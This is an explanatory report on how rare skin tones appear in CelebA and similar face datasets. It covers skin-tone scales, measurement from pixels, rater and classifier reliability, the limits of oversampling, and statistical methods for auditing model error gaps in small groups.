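# Rare skin tones in face datasets such as CelebA: performance gaps, oversampling and its limits

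## CelebA, the tasks it serves and the problem of rare skin tones

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, is a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph carries 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Smiling" or "Eyeglasses", and researchers use the collection to train and test programs that analyse faces. Like other face datasets from the web, it contains few people with very dark skin. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over several popular datasets, including CelebA, and found no significant presence of the five darkest shades of the ten-shade Monk scale in any of them. A model that sees few such faces in training may make more mistakes on them. Anyone who builds or buys such a model needs to check whether it does, and whether the usual first remedy, showing the model its few dark-skinned faces more often, works.

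### What CelebA contains

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) released CelebA with *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, which presented a neural network for predicting attributes from uncontrolled photographs. The paper appeared at a conference in 2015, so later papers usually cite it under that year. The team took the pictures from an older collection, CelebFaces, at roughly twenty per person, and had a professional labelling company mark the 40 attributes and five key points on each face. This produced more than eight million attribute labels, 20 times as many as in the largest public dataset at the time. Most of the photographs were taken by professionals, and they often show the lighting and make-up of red-carpet events.

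The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists all 40 CelebA labels, and only one, "Pale_Skin", concerns skin tone. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from image models, counts 7,005 training images (4.3 percent) and 840 test images (4.2 percent) with this label. The label is nearly useless for finding dark skin, because the other 95.7 percent of the training images range from light tans to the darkest face in the set, and no other label separates them by skin tone.

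The label is unreliable even for light skin. Dooley, Downing and colleagues, in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, checked CelebA images by hand and found pale-skinned people labelled as not pale. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases. A CelebA label is therefore an annotator's judgement of a photograph, which may be good enough for eyeglasses but is much less so for skin tone.

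CelebA's official split has 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images for tuning and 19,962 test images. Liu and colleagues divided the images by person, with about 8,000 celebrities in the training set and about 1,000 in each of the others. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026), a privacy study, instead describes the split as random over images, so that the same person could appear in more than one set. Liu and colleagues' account is more authoritative because they made the split. The difference matters because a model trained on other photographs of a test person can score well just by memorizing that person.

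The separation is probably not perfect, though. In CelebA and an older dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, Dooley and colleagues found some people listed under two spellings of their name, almost always people with non-Western names. They also found different people listed under one name, such as Jennifer Lopez and a Jennifer Driver. Someone with two entries could end up on both sides of the split, and if people with two entries mostly have non-Western names, this leakage would be uneven across skin tones.

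CelebA is old by the standards of the field but still heavily used. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) used it to test whether an image generator can produce faces with ten requested attributes present or absent. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) edits attributes in CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-quality face images, and *SEMASIA* (2026) includes CelebA in a large collection of internal representations from different models. Much of the recent work concerns fairness, and researchers study the groups for which they have labels. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) measures fairness on CelebA across "Male" and "Young", *SwordBench* takes "Male" as its target, and Park and He study perceived sex and age. A method with a good fairness score on CelebA may therefore never have been tested on dark skin.

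### Detection, attribute classification and recognition

People often say "facial recognition" for three different jobs.

- **Face detection** decides whether and where an image contains a face. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each person in the frame.
- **Face attribute classification** predicts a property of a face from a fixed list, for instance whether the person is smiling.
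- **Face recognition** decides whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate does with a traveller and a passport photo. It can also search a gallery for the person in an image.

NIST, the US standards agency, tests identity verification and image analysis in separate programmes of its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

Researchers mostly use CelebA to train attribute classifiers. The dataset's official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, recommends the images for attribute recognition, face detection, locating parts of the face, and editing or synthesis. It does not list face recognition, and the Hong Kong laboratory releases the identities only on request and allows only non-commercial research. Some researchers have used CelebA for recognition anyway, as Park and He note. But with about ten thousand people, CelebA is small for this purpose. Developers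 train recognition networks on tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

The tasks depend on one another. *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* points out that detection comes first, so a system that fails to find a dark face can neither label nor recognise it. The paper adds that few researchers had looked for bias at that stage. Recognition and attribute classification also rely on some of the same learned features. Liu and colleagues first trained their attribute network to tell 8,000 people apart, and average attribute accuracy on CelebA fell by 4 points when they left that step out. After that step, but before training on any attribute labels, they found a neuron whose response varied with race.

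Still, a result on one task is weak evidence about another. An attribute classifier predicts labels it was trained on, while a recognition model has to distinguish people who weren't in its training data. A method that evens out errors across skin tones on "Smiling" could easily fail to help with recognition.

### How a recognition model decides

Two photographs of one person always differ in light, expression, head angle and camera noise, so face recognition systems measure similarity rather than look for an exact match. As the National Academies describe it, a detector finds and crops the face, and a neural network turns the crop (often as small as 112 by 112 pixels) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Simple code then compares two embeddings and returns a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, T, that someone has chosen, the system declares the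 two faces the same person.

That leaves two ways to be wrong, and Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* gives both as the key measures in NIST's tests:

False match rate at T = (pairs of different people that score T or more) ÷ (all pairs of different people)

False non-match rate at T = (pairs of the same person that score below T) ÷ (all pairs of the same person)

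Raising the threshold T lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate. If the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap, no choice of T eliminates both kinds of error.

False matches and false non-matches affect people very differently. In a false match, the system matches your face to someone else's. A stranger could then unlock your phone, or your face could come up when the police search for another person, and the National Academies warn that such errors can damage a person's civil liberties. In a false non-match, the system doesn't recognize you, so a gate stays shut or you can't get into your own account. This is usually a nuisance, but it can be serious if there is no human to appeal to. A claim that a system makes more errors on dark-skinned people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error and the threshold.

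### Why a high average can hide a failure

Standard training goes roughly as follows. The model guesses the labels of a small batch of images. A formula called the loss puts a number on how wrong each guess was, and the training program nudges the model's internal settings so that the number goes down. Then it takes the next batch, and repeats this many thousands of times. The quantity it is trying to lower is the average loss over all images, each counted equally. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, write the goal as

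θ* = arg min (1/n) Σ Lᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's settings, n for the number of images and Lᵢ for the loss on image i. Skin tone appears nowhere in this. But one can split the same average by group. If a group makes up a share p of the data, then

average loss = p × (average loss on the group) + (1 − p) × (average loss on everyone else)

and with p at 0.005, whatever happens to the group reaches the total at one two-hundredth of its size.

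Accuracy, which people usually report at the end, has the same structure. Suppose a model misclassifies every image of a group that makes up 0.5 percent of the data and gets all the others right. Its accuracy is 99.5 percent. In CelebA's test set, that group would be about 100 images, perhaps of five people. A second model that gets this group entirely right but misclassifies one percent of the other images scores 99.0 percent, so anyone who picks models by average accuracy will pick the first one.

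CelebA has its own, milder case. Liu and colleagues reported 91 percent for their network on "Pale_Skin". If that figure is plain accuracy, it is lower than a program would get by labeling every image "not pale". Only 4.2 percent of the test images carry the "Pale_Skin" label, so such a program would be right on 95.8 percent of them without finding any pale faces.

### The claim, link by link

A common account of what goes wrong with rare skin tones, and of what to do about it, is really a chain of four claims:

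1. Some skin tones make up less than one percent of the data.
2. Models therefore cannot learn them.
3. Engineers should therefore oversample them, which means drawing the existing images of those groups more often during training.
4. Oversampling closes the gap.

Amini and colleagues proposed an early version of this for face detection in 2019. They trained a detector on CelebA faces and pictures of other things, while a second part of the network learned without labels which facial features were rare. Faces with those features were then sampled more often during training. They tested the detector on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, divided into four groups by gender and lighter or darker skin. With the strongest resampling, average accuracy across the groups rose from 95.13 to 97.36 percent, and the variance between them fell from 28.84 to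 9.43. Accuracy rose clearly for darker-skinned men and barely fell for lighter-skinned men.

This result is encouraging for oversampling, but it supports only part of the argument. Accuracy on darker-skinned men never reached that of lighter-skinned men, which Amini and colleagues attribute to the small number of such faces in the data. Their method also sampled faces with hats, glasses, tilted heads and shadows more often, so some of the gain may have come from those features rather than from skin tone. Finally, a test that divides everyone into "lighter" and "darker" cannot show what happened to a group that makes up less than one percent.

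Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the others hold. Showing that a tone is rare requires counting people as well as images. One percent of CelebA's training set is about 1,600 photographs but, at twenty per person, only about 80 people. Neither count measures a model's errors. A model may do well on a rare group if smiles look much the same on everyone. Dark photographs or wrong labels may make it do badly on a common one.

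"Cannot learn" is a much stronger statement than "has not learned", and taken literally, the chain's second claim undermines its third. Oversampling adds no new faces, so if a group's few images held too little for any model to learn from, showing them fifty times as often would not help. Oversampling makes sense only if the images contain enough information and standard training fails to use it. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a smile classifier and a passport gate.

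Even when a group is learnable and neglected, showing that oversampling is the right response requires comparing it with alternatives, such as photographing more people. Only a test on people the model has never seen can show that the gap has closed. The test must count errors separately for the rare group and use the same task the system will perform in practice.

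## Measuring skin tone and counting the rare tones

Whether a skin tone makes up less than one percent of CelebA depends on which scale is used, how the faces are placed on it, and whether photographs or people are counted. These choices can change the answer tenfold. A quarter of the faces in a large CelebA subset are dark by one measure, while about one CelebA face in forty belongs to the darkest type by another.

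### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale is a medical scale that sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Type I skin always burns and never tans, and type VI skin never burns. According to Thong, Joniak and Xiang's *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), the scale began with four types, all for white skin, and types for brown and darker skin were added later. Researchers who study faces then used it to classify skin colour.

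The Fitzpatrick scale is hard to apply to photographs because they don't show whether a person burns. Strictly speaking, a trained practitioner assigns the type in person, as Pangelinan and colleagues (2024) note in *The CHROMA FIT Dataset*. Raters who work from photographs have to guess from appearance, which includes more than skin. For *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three people label a sample of CelebA by hand. The type definitions they used mention hair and eye colour, so some very pale people with dark hair were labelled type II instead of type I. The raters also had so much trouble telling type III from type IV that the team merged the two.

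The Fitzpatrick scale's bigger weakness for finding rare dark tones is that a single category, Type VI, covers all black skin. By Lafargue and colleagues' figures, that is 10 to 15 percent of the world's population. *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for image models, rejects the scale partly because it has too little variety among darker tones.

*FACET* uses the Monk scale instead, which has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest) and describes only how skin looks. It comes in two formats: shaded balls for people who label images, and flat colour patches for researchers who need exact values. Lafargue and colleagues argue that having so many shades makes it hard to separate groups and therefore to spot bias. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, note that nobody outside the project knows how the Monk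 scale's makers chose its ten colours. They measured 2,517 faces with a calibrated instrument and used the readings to build a new scale with ten steps evenly spaced in lightness. When 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin, the colours they picked were closer to the instrument's readings on the new scale than on Monk's.

A finer scale also makes each group smaller. If 2.4 percent of the people in a dataset are type VI, and they are spread evenly over Monk shades 8, 9 and 10, each shade has 0.8 percent. The same photographs then contain three groups under one percent. A claim that a tone is rare therefore means little unless the scale is given.

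### Skin tone from pixels

Instead of asking people, one can compute skin tone from the image. A program marks which pixels are skin and converts their colours to CIELAB, a colour system designed to follow human vision. It has three numbers: L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The most common measure built on them is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

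ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the result to degrees. On a plot with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical, ITA is the angle, measured from the horizontal, of the line from the point b* = 0, L* = 50 to the skin's colour. Lighter skin has a higher ITA.

A light face with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has a fraction of 15/18, or 0.83, and an angle of about 40°. A dark face with L* = 35 and b* = 15 has a fraction of −15/15, or −1, and an angle of −45°. Thong and colleagues cite a mapping in which angles above 28° correspond to Fitzpatrick types I to III and lower angles to types IV to VI. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) puts all angles at or below 10° in a single "dark" category. Both cutoffs separate the two example faces as expected.

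A single category for all angles from 10° down can't be used to count the darkest tones separately. Even the more detailed bands that Cook and colleagues use have this problem, since four of the ten steps on their own scale fall into "dark". An auditor can avoid this by keeping the angle itself and drawing finer bands. But Cook and colleagues also object to the formula for the angle, because it leaves out a* and its reference lightness of 50 has no theoretical support.

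Thong and colleagues propose using L* directly, with a second number for hue:

h* = arctan(b*/a*), in degrees

They call skin light if its lightness (L*) is above 60, and yellow rather than red if its hue angle (h*) is above 55°. Hue picks up differences that lightness alone misses. In a set of studio portraits with self-reported ethnicity, lightness was enough to tell Black from White subjects, but most Asian subjects differed from White and Latino subjects mainly in hue.

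### How lighting moves the result

A camera records the light reflected by the skin, so dimmer lighting lowers L*. Thong and colleagues tested this with pictures of one face that a neural network had relit from different directions and at different strengths. The hue angle stayed within about two degrees, but L* ranged from 59.4 to 71.3. A cutoff of 60 would therefore classify the same person as light in most of the pictures and dark in one.

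ITA has the same problem. If the light face from the example above loses 6 points of lightness, L* falls from 65 to 59 and the angle from 40° to 27°, just under the 28° line that separates the light half of the scale from the dark half. Brightening the dark face by 6 points moves its angle from −45° to −31°, which keeps it in the dark category but would shift it on any finer scale.

Coloured light can cause a worse error, because the formula only makes sense if b* is positive. If the dark face is under a bluish lamp, so that L* is still 35 but b* is −5, the fraction becomes −15/−5, or 3. The angle is then +72°, which belongs to extremely pale skin. A black-and-white photograph has a b* of 0, so the formula divides by zero. This matters in practice for CelebA, because Dooley and colleagues found people who appear only in black and white when they checked it and Labeled Faces in the Wild by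 hand.

Some of the worst cases that Thong and colleagues show come from CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA images in which the skin area is already marked. One face in low light has an L* of 18.9, darker than the darkest step on Cook and colleagues' scale. Make-up, flushed cheeks and beards also distort the reading. According to the code repository *Skin Tone In the Wild Dataset (STW)*, outlining a face by its landmarks leaves beard, glasses and stray hair in the "skin" area, which makes the person appear darker. Removing them from one picture of a man with a thick beard raised the average red value from 119 to 138, out of 255. Nobody on the project found a way to remove stubble without also removing shaded skin.

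One can correct for lighting if the picture contains something of known colour. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, used police-style portraits taken in front of a standard grey background. They rescaled the red, green and blue values of each picture until the background was the right grey, then computed ITA. Agreement with human raters reached 96 percent or better, but only after they redrew the ITA bands. Red-carpet photographs have no such colour reference. When Matias and colleagues tried the eight-band ITA method from the dermatology study on ordinary web photographs, it was right 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing.

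Whether all this counts as error depends on what the measurement is for. Thong and colleagues deliberately measure *apparent* skin colour, the colour in the picture, because the picture is a model's only input. This works for testing whether a model fails on faces that look dark, but not for checking whether a dataset includes dark-skinned people, because it would count a pale actor in a dim room as one of them.

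### Skin tone is not race

Skin tone varies widely within a race, and people of different races can have the same tone. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), in *FairFace*, computed ITA for faces in seven race groups and found that it did not separate, for example, East Asian from White faces. They therefore had annotators judge race directly when they built FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 images with roughly equal numbers from each group. Matias and colleagues complain that FairFace's "Latino" label covers skin from Monk 1 to Monk 10 and is therefore nearly useless for studying colour. *FACET* warns against treating perceived skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

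Grouping faces by race and grouping them by skin tone can give different lists of rare groups. Lafargue and colleagues ran a race classifier trained on FairFace over their CelebA sample. The smallest group was Southeast Asian, at 13 images or 0.8 percent, while the classifier labeled 9.9 percent of the images Black. An engineer who balanced that sample by race would start with Southeast Asian faces, many of which would not have a rare skin tone. A dataset balanced by race can still lack very dark skin, because the Black people in it may mostly have medium-brown skin.

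### How well human raters agree

Unlike a formula, raters can allow for the lighting. Google Research's *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* (2023) reports that annotators can learn to do this. Cook and colleagues tested it with about 1,500 raters and pictures of eight people, each photographed with three cameras. The raters corrected for some of the difference between cameras, but they also introduced biases related to race. Earlier experiments that Cook and colleagues cite also found biases in how people see skin tone. People judge the lightness of a grey-scale face partly by the race they perceive, and redder lips make the skin around them appear lighter. The effect of lip colour could be a problem for rating CelebA, since many of the celebrities in it wear make-up.

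Raters also disagree. Krishnapriya and colleagues had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to nearly 2,000 portraits of African-American men. All three agreed on only 36 percent of the images in one half of the sample and 31 percent in the other. Showing the raters example faces for each type did not help, and correcting the colours helped a little. But most disagreements were small. After the correction, any two raters were within one type of each other at least 89 percent of the time. These were controlled portraits, and Krishnapriya and colleagues expect much more disagreement on web photographs.

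Matias and colleagues provide the best test on such photographs. Their dataset, Skin Tone in the Wild, has 42,313 images of 3,564 people, collected from seven older datasets that include CelebA. One expert labelled everyone on the Monk scale using a ten-page protocol. Two more people then labelled 1,000 of the people in the dataset, 100 from each tone. On average, two raters chose the same tone for 38.8 percent of the people and were within one step of each other for 88 percent. The paper also reports correlation-type measures of agreement of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Those measures rise when the sample is spread widely over the scale, as it was here by design, so they are weak evidence of whether raters can tell a 9 from a 10.

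This makes the share of any single Monk tone unreliable, but the share of a wider range is less so. A count of everyone from 7 to 10 is the same whether someone is labeled 9 or 10, and only the labels of people near the border between 6 and 7 can change it.

Even a wide range is safe only if the raters read the scale in the same way. When Google Research asked photographers in the United States and India to rate the same picture, the Americans placed the person between 5 and 7, and the Indians between 3 and 5. Averaging within either team would not remove this shift. *FACET* tries to preserve the uncertainty by having three annotators rate each person and letting each annotator choose several tones. An auditor can then check whether a conclusion holds at both ends of each person's range of tones.

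### Classifiers, and the trap of familiar people

Rating 200,000 images by hand is expensive, so auditors train a classifier on a smaller labelled set and use it to rate the rest. General-purpose models are a poor substitute for this classifier. *Towards Fair and Accurate Skin Tone Recognition and Generation* (2025) found that large models that take both images and text, including LLaVA and Phi, had significant difficulty with skin tone in web photographs.

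Matias and colleagues trained a network called SkinToneNet for the job. On people from Skin Tone in the Wild whom it had not seen in training, it matched the label exactly 43 percent of the time and came within one step 87 percent of the time. This is about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. It did less well on images from elsewhere:

| Test images | Exact tone | Within one step |
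|---|---|---|
| Skin Tone in the Wild, new people | 43% | 87% |
| Monk Skin Tone Examples (19 people) | 36% | 86% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |

The older approach computes colour statistics from the skin pixels and passes them to a simple classifier. Its accuracy was close to chance on the outside images. Within Skin Tone in the Wild, it mostly predicted the two most common tones, even after the team balanced the training data.

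These figures are modest compared with the 99 percent that some earlier papers reported, but Matias and colleagues give a reason to distrust the higher figures. In their dataset, all photographs of the same person share one label, so a model can score well on people from its training data just by recognising them. To show this, they split the data once by image and once by person. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the ten tones. Guessing scores 10 percent.

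| How they split the data | Simple colour classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| By image, so people appear in both sets | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| The same models, tested on new people | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| By person from the start | 33.1% | 43.5% |

The simple classifier scored highest on the leaky test, where some people were also in the training data, but its accuracy was close to chance on new people. So when a skin-tone tool has a very high reported accuracy, it is worth checking whether the people in the test were also in its training data.

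Splitting the data by person doesn't remove every shortcut the model could learn. According to Matias and colleagues, CASIA-Face-Africa was the only open dataset they could find with tones 7 to 10, so nearly all the very dark faces in their training data came from one collection, with its own cameras and settings. SkinToneNet takes in the whole picture, including the background, so it could have learned to associate dark tones partly with the look of that collection. It would then miss some dark-skinned people in other kinds of photos, such as those taken at a film premiere. Its reasonable score on the Monk examples suggests that this effect is limited, but those examples show only 19 people.

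### What the counts of CelebA show

Matias and colleagues used the classifier SkinToneNet to measure skin tone in eight datasets. They found no significant presence of Monk tones 6 to 10 in CelebA, and those tones were also scarce in the other seven, including VGGFace2, a large web collection for training recognition systems. Only FACET, FairFace and FERET, an older government dataset, had a reasonable share of tones 3 to 5, so most faces in CelebA and VGGFace2 must be near the light end of the scale. The lightest tone was scarce as well. Matias and colleagues associate it with the far north of Scandinavia and had trouble finding enough examples for their own dataset.

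The audit shows the shares only as bars in a chart, and the text does not give a percentage for any tone. The numbering is also unclear, because the passage on the results mentions "tones 0 and 1" although the Monk scale starts at 1. If the numbers there are one too low, "6 or higher" means Monk 7 and above. Rerunning the audit cannot yet settle this because, according to the project's repository, the posted code and data do not match the paper.

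Other researchers have published numbers for CelebA or parts of it, using different measures.

| Count | Images | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thong and colleagues | 30,000 (CelebAMask-HQ) | Dark: L* of 60 or less | 25.6% |
| Thong and colleagues | 30,000 (CelebAMask-HQ) | Dark and yellow: hue also above 55° | 6.3% |
| Lafargue and colleagues | about 1,560 (CelebA) | Fitzpatrick V, by hand | 9.5% |
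| Lafargue and colleagues | about 1,560 (CelebA) | Fitzpatrick VI, by hand | 2.4% |
| Matias and colleagues | CelebA | Monk 6 to 10, by classifier | "no significant presence" |

Thong and colleagues' figure of a quarter is the least informative one here for counting rare tones, because a cutoff at 60 groups tanned and badly lit people with those whose skin is really dark. It is more useful for comparing datasets. In FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from the web, 33.7 percent fell below the same cutoff, so CelebAMask-HQ leans further towards light skin.

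The hand count by Lafargue and colleagues comes closest to a direct measure of how common type VI skin is in CelebA. It found 37 images of type VI, or 2.4 percent of the sample. If the sample were random, the true share would probably be between about 1.7 and 3.2 percent, which is small but above one percent. A share of 2.4 percent across all of CelebA would be around 4,800 images.

However, the sample may not mirror CelebA. Lafargue and colleagues describe it as random, but their percentages for men, women and everyone together fit only if about 30 percent of the images show women. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that most face datasets are between 40 and 60 percent male. The labels also put 31 percent of the men but only 2 percent of the women in type I, a gap that probably has more to do with make-up, hair and lighting than with skin. Type I makes up 22 percent of the sample overall, five times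 the share of images with CelebA's own "Pale_Skin" label. The lightest group in CelebA is therefore common by the Fitzpatrick ratings, uncommon by the original labels and scarce by the Monk classifier's results.

The hand count is also hard to reconcile with the audit. Types V and VI together make up almost 12 percent of Lafargue and colleagues' sample, and one would expect many of these people to be at Monk 6 or above. SkinToneNet may miss dark faces in CelebA for the reason given above, but the human labels used to train it gave a similar result. After labelling all their data, Matias and colleagues concluded that only FairFace and CASIA-Face-Africa contained tones above 4. Their expert may have read the scale as the Indian photographers did, rating everyone a step or two lighter than an American would. The classifier learned from that expert's labels, some of them on CelebA images, so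 the audit is not an independent check.

No published count seems to give an exact share below 1 percent for any single skin tone in CelebA. The darkest Monk tones are quite likely that rare, given the audit and how finely the ten-shade scale divides a small group. The evidence is better for groups that combine skin tone and sex. Lafargue and colleagues classed about 1 percent of the women as type VI, which is about five pictures in their sample. Since women are only part of the dataset, type VI women must make up well under 1 percent of the images on any plausible mix of the sexes.

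### How a few mistakes swamp a rare group

Suppose a dataset has 200,000 images, and 1,000 of them, or 0.5 percent, show people from the rare group. An auditor runs a classifier that is far better than any described above. It finds 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly puts only 1 percent of the other 199,000 images, or 1,990, in the group. Of the 2,790 images marked "rare", only 800, or 29 percent, show people from the group.

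As a result, the group appears to make up 1.4 percent of the data, nearly three times its real share. If an engineer oversamples the marked images, seven in ten of the extra images will show people from other groups.

The auditor can correct the count on paper. Write p for the true share, s for the share of the group that the classifier finds (here 0.8) and f for the share of other images that it wrongly includes (here 0.01). Then

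reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / 0.79, which is 0.005, the right answer. But the auditor has to know f very precisely. If the auditor had used labelled images to estimate f and got 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected estimate would be about 500 images. At 0.8 percent, it would be about 1,500. Estimating f to within 0.2 points takes nearly 10,000 hand-checked images from outside the group, and f may change from one dataset to the next, as SkinToneNet's scores did. Lafargue and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem because their classifier never exceeded 65 percent accuracy on CelebA, where labelling every face type II would have scored 56 percent. They built the expected errors into their statistical tests instead of relying on the raw counts.

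For a group this small, it is usually better to check the marked images by hand. At ten seconds each, one person can check all 2,790 in about eight hours and remove the false alarms, except for borderline cases on which raters would disagree. The 200 images that the classifier missed are harder to find. They are scattered among the 197,210 unmarked images, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. Lowering the classifier's threshold for "rare" and checking the longer list by hand will find more of them.

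### Counting people instead of images

At twenty photographs per person, the 1,000 images in the example show only about 50 people. For most purposes, the number of people matters more than the number of images, because a model or an auditor learns much less about dark-skinned women from twenty pictures of one woman than from one picture each of twenty women. The pictures of each person may also be very similar. Dooley and colleagues found that many people in CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild have several photographs from the same event, and that the same photograph often appears more than once with a different crop or contrast.

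Dividing the number of images by twenty gives only a rough count of people, because twenty is an average. If the people in the rare group are less famous and have ten pictures each, 1,000 images would show 100 people rather than 50, so an auditor should count the identities directly.

Labelling people instead of images also cuts the work to about a twentieth. A rater who sees several photographs of someone side by side can discount one taken under blue stage lighting. For the same reason, taking the median over a person's pictures should make an automatic measure steadier, provided they weren't all taken in the same bad lighting. But a single label per person can't reflect a tan, heavy make-up or an overexposed shot. Person labels are therefore better for finding out who is in the dataset, while image labels are better for finding out which pictures a model gets wrong.

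Labels assigned per person depend on the identity labels, which contain errors. Dooley and colleagues found split and merged names, and some entries are not the names of real people. One is Neela Rasgotra, a television character played by Parminder Nagra (whom Dooley and colleagues call Parminder Singh), and another is a band. Some pictures contain several faces, so a program may measure the wrong person's skin. In a group of 50 people, three or four such mistakes would change the count noticeably.

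Dooley and colleagues built InterRace, a cleaned dataset of 7,447 images of 2,545 people drawn from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. Eight raters gave each person a Fitzpatrick type, and the most common answer became the label. By these labels, 1,744 people have lighter skin (types I to III) and 801, or 31 percent, have darker skin (types IV to VI). The team sought out people with darker skin, so the 31 percent is not an estimate of their share in CelebA. But an auditor can use the CelebA people in InterRace to check a skin-tone classifier before trusting it with the rest of CelebA, at least for separating lighter from darker skin.

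The 50 people in the example also have to be divided between training and testing. If the proportions match CelebA's official split, about 40 would be used for training and five for testing.

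## Testing how much worse a model does on a rare group

Five test people are too few to show whether a model works on a group. An auditor who wants a usable answer will usually have to find more, and should then do four things:

1. Choose the task the system will perform and the errors that matter in it.
2. Count those errors separately for each skin tone, and for each skin tone combined with gender.
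3. Work out a confidence interval for every figure, allowing for repeated photographs of the same person.
4. Repeat the test on photographs from a source that did not supply the training images.

### Choosing the errors and the groups

Accuracy can differ between groups even when the model treats them identically. Suppose a smile classifier is right on 95 percent of smiling faces and 85 percent of unsmiling ones, whatever the skin tone. If 80 percent of the light-skinned people in the test are smiling but only 40 percent of the dark-skinned people are, accuracy will be 93 percent for the light-skinned group and 89 percent for the dark-skinned one. This gap comes entirely from the different shares of smiling faces. Reporting the rates of missed smiles and false smiles separately removes it, as does weighting the pictures so that both groups have the same share of smiling faces. *Understanding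 challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends weighted estimates for such problems.

Splitting test results by skin tone alone can hide the worst ones. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports overall error rates of 8.5 percent for lighter skin and 9.7 percent for darker skin on a dataset with Fitzpatrick ratings, a relative gap of about 14 percent. Among younger adults with a masculine appearance, there were 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people, a relative gap of 35 percent.

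But finer splits produce more false alarms. Splitting the accuracy on each of CelebA's 40 labels by ten Monk shades and two sexes gives 800 figures. If an auditor tests each one for a gap at the usual 5 percent level, about 40 will look significant even if the model has no gaps. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for such comparisons, picks out groups by both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it. Naming the one or two comparisons that matter before looking at any results is safer still.

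*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a summary score for combined groups that uses each group's confidence interval as well as its raw gap. This should keep chance results in tiny groups from dominating the score, but it can also hide real gaps in those groups, since a sample of five people will rarely give an interval narrow enough to establish a gap. An auditor who uses such a score should also list the groups that are too small to judge.

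### What 100 images can show

At 0.5 percent of CelebA's test set, a rare group has about 100 images. Suppose a smile classifier gets 90 right. The textbook 95 percent confidence interval for a share p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here gives 90 percent, plus or minus about 6 points. If the auditor could repeat the test many times on fresh images, about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the model's true accuracy.

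The formula breaks down when groups are small and accuracy is high. If the model gets every image right, the interval has no width at all, as if the auditor were certain that it never fails. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations for text classifiers, where the same statistics apply. With high accuracy and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval sometimes contained the true value 60 percent of the time or less. The Wilson interval does much better:

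(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

The midpoint of the 95 percent Wilson interval (z = 1.96) is roughly the accuracy the model would have if two right and two wrong answers were added to the data. For a model that gets 90 out of 100 right, the interval runs from 83 to 94 percent.

Both formulas assume that every image is a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong if the 100 images show five people, 20 times each, because a model that misreads someone in one picture is more likely to misread them in the next. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

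design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of images per person, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person. ρ is 0 if errors fall on people at random, and 1 if the model is always right on some people and always wrong on others. With 20 images per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 100 images give about as much information as 10 independent ones.

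A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. A model that is right on every picture of four people and on half the pictures of a fifth scores 90 percent overall, with a correlation of about 0.5. Gender stays the same across pictures of a person, so a model may well repeat its mistake on the same face. Smiling varies between pictures, so its correlation is probably lower. Anglin used about 0.1 as a moderate value. An auditor can estimate the correlation from the roughly 1,000 people in CelebA's whole test set, although it may differ in the rare group.

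Having only five people adds further uncertainty, because they give a poor estimate of how much people vary. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective number of images by (z/t)², where t comes from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. For five people this is (1.96/2.78)², or about half. The table shows Wilson intervals for the same 90 right answers, with this correction in the two rows for five people.

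| Who is in the 100 images | Effective images before the correction | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different people | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 5 people, correlation 0.1 | 34 | 68% to 97% |
| 5 people, correlation 0.5 | 10 | 45% to 99% |

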